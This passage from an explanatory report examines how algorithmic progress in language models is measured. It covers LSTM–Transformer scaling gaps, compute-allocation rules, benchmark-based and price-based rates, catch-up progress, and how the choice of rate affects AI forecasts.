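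Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model work well together. An old part may hurt performance more in a modern model than it did in its original setting, in which case the test overstates the new part's benefit.

The size of this mismatch depends on the method of comparison. The 1.33 figure comes from comparing curves fitted to runs of many sizes. Comparing individual training curves gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and increases the gap to the LSTM to 5.9. Either way, separate gains overstate the combined one, but the amount is uncertain.

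### The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes on the same web text, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. Of the designs they trained, only the LSTM scaled very differently. Its fitted exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.089 for the retro Transformer. Switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW hardly changed the exponent.

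With these exponents, the gap between LSTMs and modern Transformers grows in proportion to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.28, so a hundredfold increase in that compute multiplies the gap by about 3.6. In the table, "frontier" means the compute used by that year's leading training runs, which grew about 4.2-fold annually.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's |
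|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 29 |
| Frontier in 2017 | about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77 |
| Frontier in 2023 | about 10²² FLOP | 352 |

The first two rows use the modern Transformer. The other two use the retro Transformer, trained with 2020 advice on how to divide compute, so they leave out later improvements.

Only the first figure is well supported by experiments. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM runs used only about 10¹⁷. Matching the 2023 frontier would take an LSTM about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the largest run.

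Ho and colleagues had estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of about 60-fold, regardless of scale. That figure lies between the measured gap in tiny models and the extrapolated gap in large ones, as one would expect from an average over models of many sizes.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

With a fixed compute budget (C), a developer must choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's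 fitted law gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's law as correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule instead. Their formula gives these gains from switching:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
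| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

The gain from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' mistake shrinks to almost nothing around 10¹⁹ FLOP and then grows. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models the group had tested, and at those scales it made little difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected it until 2022 partly for this reason and partly because the necessary experiments required many huge training runs.

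Whether this switch counts as algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Compared with a model trained by Kaplan's rule, it looks like an improvement that varies with scale, but it only corrects an error. A developer who had always divided compute well would have gained nothing from it.

### The total since 2012

In their latest text, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.1 a year or a halving time of about 11 months. It is close to the product of four factors: 352 for the switch from LSTMs, about 3.5 for dividing compute better, 2 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.33 for the smaller changes. (A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Its factor comes from other studies, because such models are hard to train at small scale.)

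The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, as does the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Other writers mostly use that figure. Revised experiments and fits halved the total between versions of the paper, so it is not a precise measurement.

Even so, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in both versions. In the first, they contributed a factor of 2,700 to the total of 6,930, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this 2.6 as a separate, low estimate of progress. Over eleven years, it amounts to about 9% a year, or a halving time of about eight years, compared with about eight months in Ho and colleagues' equation. But it leaves out better data, so it underestimates the combined effect of everything that helps small models.

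The new total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues had suggested that better data, better tokenization and many small innovations could fill the smaller gap left by the first version. They may fill this larger gap too, but the 22,000 is so uncertain that even a perfect match would have been weak confirmation.

### Sixty-three per cent a year or none

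*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and changes nothing except compute until 2025. Its models are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. An analyst who compares each model with an LSTM would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, although the company's algorithms never changed.

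Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation for a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each identical in design to the last but trained with more compute:

| Reference algorithm | Apparent progress of the same series |
|---|---|
| LSTM | about 63% a year |
| Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | varies with compute |
| Ordinary (dense) Transformer | 0% a year |

Each model looks better than the last when compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale. Each has the same twofold advantage over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so the estimated rate of progress against them is zero. When the comparison is with Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, the formula behind the previous table implies progress of about 12% a year as compute rises from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP and about 70% a year as it rises from 10²³ to 10²⁴.

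All of these rates are valid. The first measures how much compute the switch saves someone who would otherwise still be using LSTMs. It is a poor guide to how much algorithms will improve next year, because a developer could report 63% a year indefinitely without improving on current models.

The estimate of zero progress depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a flat twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the series would show progress even against dense Transformers, and only a mixture-of-experts baseline would bring it to zero. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues allow that better methods of scaling these models might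 be scale-dependent, but they place those methods outside the years studied.

An alternative is to hold compute fixed. Forethought takes the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025, which show a 21,400-fold gain as compute grew, and calculates that the gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP was 155-fold. This raises the halving time from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch from LSTMs. Without that switch, the remaining gains are a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models and 1.33 from the smaller changes, which together give a halving time of nearly six years.

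### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformer experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extends the curves to about 10²³. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the newsletter in which Ho reassessed his equation, calls this "heroically extrapolating". The gap between two fitted lines might behave differently at larger scales. Ho reports that Gundlach's team had little compute for the project. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

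Small errors in the exponents cause larger errors in the predicted loss the further one extrapolates the curves. To show this, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, using two methods. The first tilts the curve around 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the loss there still matches the experiments. The second changes only the exponent, which also moves the curve away from the measured data.

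| Exponent difference | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| 25% smaller, curve held at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 1.8 |
| 25% larger, curve held at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 35,860 | 2.6 |
| 25% smaller, curve not held | 17 | 1.3 |
| 25% larger, curve not held | 2.16 million | 3.8 |

The first pair of alternatives is more meaningful because the second contradicts the experiments. The first pair still spans a 74-fold range, and the 22,000 falls well within it. In every case, most of the gain comes from the two scale-dependent changes.

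The statistical uncertainty in the fitted exponents is at most 0.001. The larger risk is that the LSTMs were not trained as well as they could have been. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but few studies have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs on small datasets. When Gundlach and colleagues turned it off, the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute. If they had kept the recommended dropout setting, the gap to Transformers could have looked several times wider, and another overlooked setting could still narrow it.

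A two-layer LSTM did worse than the study's one-layer version at every scale, and earlier work on speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. The study's Transformer exponent agrees with one earlier study that used the same tokenizer and found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. Transformer exponents therefore vary more between studies than the 0.026 gap between LSTMs and Transformers in this one. That does not invalidate a comparison on the same data, but the gap may not carry over to other data.

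The comparison also depends on which LSTM is the baseline. The paper uses a generic design that was available in 2012, which is the right choice for a history of progress. But *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute. This suggests that LSTMs do not have to scale badly, and that the 352-fold gap reflects how people built them as well as the basic idea of reading token by token.

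### Effects that small experiments miss

Some changes make a large run possible without saving compute in a small one. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into preventing this. If a run with the old algorithm would fail at some scale, no amount of compute would let it match the new one, and the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value there. A test at 10¹⁶ FLOP might measure the same change as a gain of 5%. The small factors for changes like rescaling and learning-rate schedules are therefore less informative about large models than they look.

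Other gains shrink with scale. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 has described many changes that look good in small models but not in large ones. Forethought cites a study that found filtering training data helps at low compute but hurts at high compute. Counting only improvements that grow with scale would therefore exaggerate how much large developers benefit.

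The experiment also leaves out data almost entirely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, while the best was ten times as efficient as older ones. They did not test tokenizers either, though they cite an estimate that poor tokenization can raise training cost by 68%.

Patel and Han got a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes in larger runs, with no LSTMs involved. This fits the finding that progress since the Transformer has been slow apart from better data and more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, a small, fixed target, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That seems to conflict with the finding, but faster code can cut training time without cutting FLOP.

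The same paper accepts that past improvements depended on scale, but suggests this may be because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed algorithms that favour large runs. If so, slow progress at small scale is partly a result of that focus, and would not show how much progress researchers could make there if they tried.

### Adding techniques to a plain model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, from compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. They first estimated gains from published papers: 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which uses only some earlier tokens. They classified all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances gave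 gains of at most 1.7 times in FLOP.

These estimates depend heavily on the papers' baselines. The Transformer's upper figure compares one Transformer with a group of translation models whose outputs were combined, and such a group takes many times more computation to train than a single model. The top figure for mixture-of-experts comes from DeepSeek-V3, which took 11 times fewer processor-hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That gap also includes the effects of every other difference between the two companies' methods.

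Sanderson and colleagues then ran their own tests, adding techniques to a plain language model of about 50 million parameters and to one of about 110 million:

| Technique added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescaling internal values) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reorganized memory use) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
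| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares some calculations) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent techniques at the bottom of the table hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, as the researchers expected. But neither showed a benefit, so the experiment does not demonstrate that the gains appear at scale. The reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the losses, because in the larger model both techniques ended with a lower loss than the plain baseline, which by the researchers' definition should mean a gain above 1. When the model roughly doubled in size, the techniques they call compute-independent lost much of their advantage, and the combined gain nearly halved. All runs lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the larger model needs to finish training, so some of these patterns may reflect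 how early the runs stopped.

In this test, the product of the separate gains is close to the measured combined gain. In the smaller model, 1.84 × 1.87 × 1.06 is 3.65, and the measured gain was 3.48. Gundlach and colleagues found a large shortfall instead. One possible reason for the difference is that Sanderson and colleagues added techniques to a plain model, while Gundlach's team removed them from a modern one. As with Jordan's image classifiers, the value of a technique depends on which others the model uses.

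FLOP counts also don't capture speedups like that of FlashAttention, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 while barely changing the number of operations.

### Larger models and later stages of training

*Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of the same name on model design, tested an add-on called Canon layers well above these scales. The layers saved about 30% of the training tokens in Transformers with 8 billion parameters. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference had been almost invisible. The researchers attribute this to the insensitivity of the smaller test, not to the design, because artificial tasks had revealed the advantage in models about 80 times smaller. An improvement that seems to appear only at large scale may therefore also exist at smaller scales, hidden by noise. This explanation does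 not fit the LSTM result, where the gap was already clear in the smallest models and grew steadily.

Much less is known about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for good answers. Gundlach and colleagues studied a period that does not include it, though they cite an estimate that the gains from the first reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought thinks such training is probably scale-dependent, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before developers can reward it, but finds no study that measures the gain as a function of compute. Epoch AI points to one experiment in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

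*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight post-training algorithms in about 240 runs, on models of four sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Rankings reversed between model sizes, tasks and scoring methods. Changing the formula an algorithm optimizes moved scores by about one percentage point, while changing model size moved them by about 50 points. The study has no results for its reinforcement learning method at the two largest sizes, because each of that method's runs needed two GPUs.

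## Test scores and prices as yardsticks for language models

GPT-5 scores higher than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it as an example of a more efficient model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the saving to OpenAI's focus on post-training (the stages after pretraining), which it applied to a smaller model.

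When the target is a test score rather than perplexity, algorithmic progress includes gains from post-training and from reasoning at answer time, in which a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers usually record only pretraining compute, so these gains look like a reduction in the compute needed. Distillation from a stronger model has the same effect if nobody counts the teacher's compute.

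Developers can also raise test scores by buying training data that resembles the questions, and the questions themselves can leak into the training data. Perplexity, by contrast, improves when models learn skills that nobody wants. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* gives the examples of knowing what internet spam looked like in different years and recognising badly processed web pages.

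### Thirty-eight tests on one scale

Tests of language models wear out quickly. Once the leading models answer nearly every question, a test can't tell them apart, and a test hard enough to separate them gives most older models a score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models link the tests they took. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

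To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, the researchers assume capability C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that one developer trained in several sizes by the same method. Only three families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data, and their average k is 0.168. Among the models that set capability records, b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

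The range around that 6 runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the rise in capability is attributed to compute, which leaves more for algorithms, and each unit of that remainder then converts into a larger amount of compute. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies a 20-fold gain. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

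They also tried other methods on largely the same data:

| Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|
| Main method, models with record capability | 6-fold |
| Main method, models with record algorithmic quality | 9-fold |
| Main method, distilled models included | 5-fold |
| k from all models instead of three families | 2.7-fold |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold |
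| Lines through models of similar capability (median) | 10-fold |

The last method gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the band of capability. The compute needed fell 3-fold a year for models between 0.9 and 1.2 units, and 400-fold a year for models between 1.2 and 1.5 units. Each estimate is based on a handful of models, so the researchers use this method only as a check.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute at every scale. The researchers acknowledge that progress could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this. The LSTM and Transformer experiments suggest that the assumption is false for at least some large improvements, so a figure of 6-fold may not apply to a developer with a small budget.

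To check for tuning, the researchers compared capabilities estimated from nine recent tests whose results leading developers publish with capabilities estimated from ten that developers do not report. Estimates from the first set were only 0.12 units higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With a k of 0.168, however, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute. The result makes very large distortions unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Developers may also tune their models to whole types of question, which would raise scores on both sets.

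A single overall score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index based on the same approach. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

Epoch AI also offers a simpler comparison. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Judging by the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's older models, this improvement is equivalent to a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year.

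### How much compute reasoning training is worth

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, the first reasoning model, to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain. It fits a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Other pairs of models and other tests gave gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10, although the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

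Some of this gain comes from the extra computation at answer time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI assumes it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The assumption is debatable, but it allows a rough estimate that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3, because the two factors multiply. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

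*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* puts more weight on this second part. It argues that reinforcement learning mainly makes it worthwhile to use far more compute on each answer, which improves results but has to be repeated every time someone uses the model. The disagreement matters for measurement because a count of training compute leaves out this recurring compute.

The gain also depends on the test. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did much better on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so provide a clear training signal, but barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science tests, which are among the tests with the largest gains.

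Epoch AI's method may also underestimate the gain. OpenAI's algorithms improved between the older models, so the fitted curve overstates how much extra compute alone improved performance. As a result, the estimate of how much compute would have been needed to match o1 is too low. In any case, the tenfold gain came from one innovation and is not a yearly rate. It would multiply the yearly rate by 10 over a one-year period that includes o1's release, and by about 1.26 over a ten-year period.

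### Catching up with a score that another model has reached

Once one developer has reached a certain score, others usually match it with less compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the necessary compute falls. It differs from frontier progress, which is the increase in the best achievable performance due to better algorithms. Later developers know that the score is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs.

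MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, measures catch-up among models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's report.) The method combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each threshold on the index, from 5 points upwards in steps of 5, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. It then fits a line to their compute over time. Some of the thresholds gave these results:

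| Score threshold | Models on the line | Period covered | Fall in compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median decline over all thresholds is 16-fold a year, which means halving about every three months. The headline figure of 60-fold (57 before rounding) is a weighted geometric mean. The analyst chose the weights by judgement and gave none to thresholds of 50 and above.

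The line at 45 points accounts for much of the difference between 16 and 57. If we drop it and keep the other weights, the average falls to about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute, and a week is too short for a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Eight of the twelve lines cover less than a year, so converting to a yearly rate magnifies accidents like this one, as it did with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

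The analysis drew objections when it appeared on the forum LessWrong. One critic argued that the result came mostly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted figure fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but noted that it was a large drop from removing two models.

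Other objections still stand. Later models have had more chance to train on the tests, and the index contains many kinds of task that nobody was training for in 2023. The developers of some leading models, including o1, have not revealed enough for a reliable compute estimate, so the lines omit those models. The critic thought the wide spread of results showed that the method was unreliable, but agreed that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year.

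Reasoning at answer time complicates the figure further. As a check, the analysis compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and at typical prices this cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Prices exaggerate the difference, since the newer model probably costs its operator less per token. Even so, someone who pays for the answers gains much less than the drop in training compute suggests.

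After weighing other evidence, the analyst's best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Both sides also forecast how much less compute would be needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient open model, a year after its release. The analyst predicted a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold, so they disagreed much more about the method than about what would happen.

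### What it costs to get the same score

Price is an attractive yardstick because companies publish it, while they often keep training compute secret. But price measures the cost of running a model, not of training it, and it also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score on each of six tests. Prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 40-fold a year according to a fitted line, which starts above the first listed price and ends below the last. The listed prices fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. The 900-fold rate appears to be for GPT-4o's score on the same test, where the line covers four models over seven months.

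Newer models often write far more tokens per answer, so a price per token can fall while the cost of a finished task does not. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens that each model used to complete a test. (Hans Gundlach also led the LSTM and Transformer experiments.) Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted a formula in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date:

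| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 | too few models | too few models |

Each number is the factor by which the cost of reaching a given score fell per year. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use open models to exclude the effect of shrinking profit margins. They then divide out the effect of cheaper hardware and attribute the remaining factor of about 3 per year to algorithms, which they define broadly to include better data and distillation.

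The hardware adjustment contains a small inconsistency. It assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but its source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which is a fall in cost of only 23%. Using 23% raises the GPQA figure from 3.2 to 3.5. The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, not just those that were the best value at the time, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA dropped to 0.85, which means no progress. The 90% interval around the 3.2 is also wide, from 1.5 to 6.8. The figure of 3 is a reasonable estimate for buyers who always choose the best value, but it is of little use for judging the average model.

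As with chess engines, the rate depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. Developers keep transferring the abilities of larger models to small, cheap ones, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. If so, the price of reaching a given score falls only after someone has paid to train the larger model.

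The cost of getting the best available score has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly higher score needs a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much. After holding cost fixed, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast over time. On the mathematics and software tests, higher spending explained much less of the progress.

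Other price studies give both higher and lower rates. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a decline equivalent to about 64-fold a year. For example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014 per task. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which is 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Those rates seem to follow categories of product. An economy model of 2026 is much better than one of 2023, so a buyer who stays in one category gets most of the benefit as higher quality rather than a lower price.

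### The same model size and the same training text

The slowest rate comes from a test that excludes nearly all of these effects. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The model can use at most 124 million parameters for each token, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and everyone trains on the same text. The FLOP needed to reach the target has fallen by an estimated factor of roughly 30. The starting program copied a design from 2019, so this gain reflects seven years of methods and averages about 1.6-fold a year.

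Crediting the whole gain to the two years of the contest instead would give a rate of about 5.5-fold a year. The longer period is probably fairer, since entrants could draw on all the research published since 2019. But the estimate also depends on how well the contest represents the field, because some winning tricks work only on small models.

Newer programs match GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test with roughly a tenth of the training tokens, because they use better text and make fewer repeated passes over it. Including this saving raises the total gain to about 300-fold, or a little over 2.2-fold a year.

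OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat later reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. As a rough guess, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data. The total saving works out to 2.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold without the cheaper hardware and 1.3-fold from the learning algorithms alone.

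### Why 1.6, 3 and 60 can all be correct

The published rates for language models answer different questions:

| Rate per year | Question it answers | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | How much less compute does it take to train a small model of fixed size on the same text to the same loss? | 2019–2026 | Model design and training method |
| 3 (perplexity) | How much less compute does it take to train a model that predicts text equally well? | 2012–2023 | Also better data and gains that grow with scale |
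| 3 (price) | How much less compute does it take to run a model with the same test score? | 2024–2025 | Also post-training and distillation, but not the cost of training |
| 6 | How much less compute does it take to train a leading model with the same capability across many tests? | Mostly 2023–2025 | Also post-training and reasoning, but distilled models excluded where known |
| 16 to 60 | How much less compute does it take to match a score that another model has already reached? | 2023–2025 | Also distillation and any tuning to the tests |

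The rate rises as the question allows more kinds of improvement, although the rate in the last row is high partly because of short periods and a few unusual models. The last row is relevant to a company that wants to copy last year's best model, and the first row to one that wants to train the same small model more cheaply.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3 to 60 times a year. Better data would not necessarily narrow that range, because its two ends measure different things. Estimates that agree can also mislead if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates look like independent confirmation of one another: a halving every eight months, a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive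 Dario Amodei, and the 3-fold fall in running costs. But the first concerns text prediction, the second appears to include better use of hardware, and the third does not measure training at all.

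## What the choice of rate does to AI forecasts

To predict when AI will reach a given level of ability, forecasters usually treat more compute and better algorithms as interchangeable. They calculate effective compute by multiplying physical training compute by the algorithmic gain since some reference year. If a developer trains with 4 times as much compute as last year, using algorithms that need a third as much for the same performance, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. Forecasters extrapolate both factors to find the year when their product reaches the amount they assume the ability requires.

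Physical compute has grown fairly steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has increased 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. For the algorithmic factor, forecasters have to choose among many measurements of progress, and they have chosen different ones.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the brain. It started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers, but assumed a halving time of about two to three years because Cotra expected slower progress on the abilities that matter than on ImageNet, a narrow benchmark that researchers were optimising for directly. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI progress might speed up also relied mainly on image classifiers, but let the rate change with the amount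 of research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, multiplies training compute by "software efficiency" in its current model and takes its starting rate from language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the 3-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from perplexity.

### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Suppose a forecaster thinks some ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, the wait in years is log(1,000) / log(g × a).

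| Algorithmic gain per year | Source of the rate | Years if compute grows 4-fold a year | Years if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra's 2020 assumption (halving in 2.5 years) | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1.6 | NanoGPT speedrun | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| 3 | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | Ho's 2026 best guess for all of training | 1.9 | 3.0 |

As long as compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, it would produce the thousandfold gain in five years without any algorithmic progress. The choice of algorithmic rate therefore changes the forecast by little more than two years, compared with 22 years if compute stopped growing.

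The rate also has to match how the forecaster counts compute. For example, the 2.5-fold yearly fall in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss comes partly from faster code, which lets each chip do more operations per second. A forecaster who counts physical compute in FLOP has already included those extra operations, so applying this rate would count them twice.

### If compute stops growing

The last column is based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace after compute stopped growing. The work on scale-dependent improvements gives reason to doubt this. Forecasters normally assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only if there is enough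 compute to exploit them.

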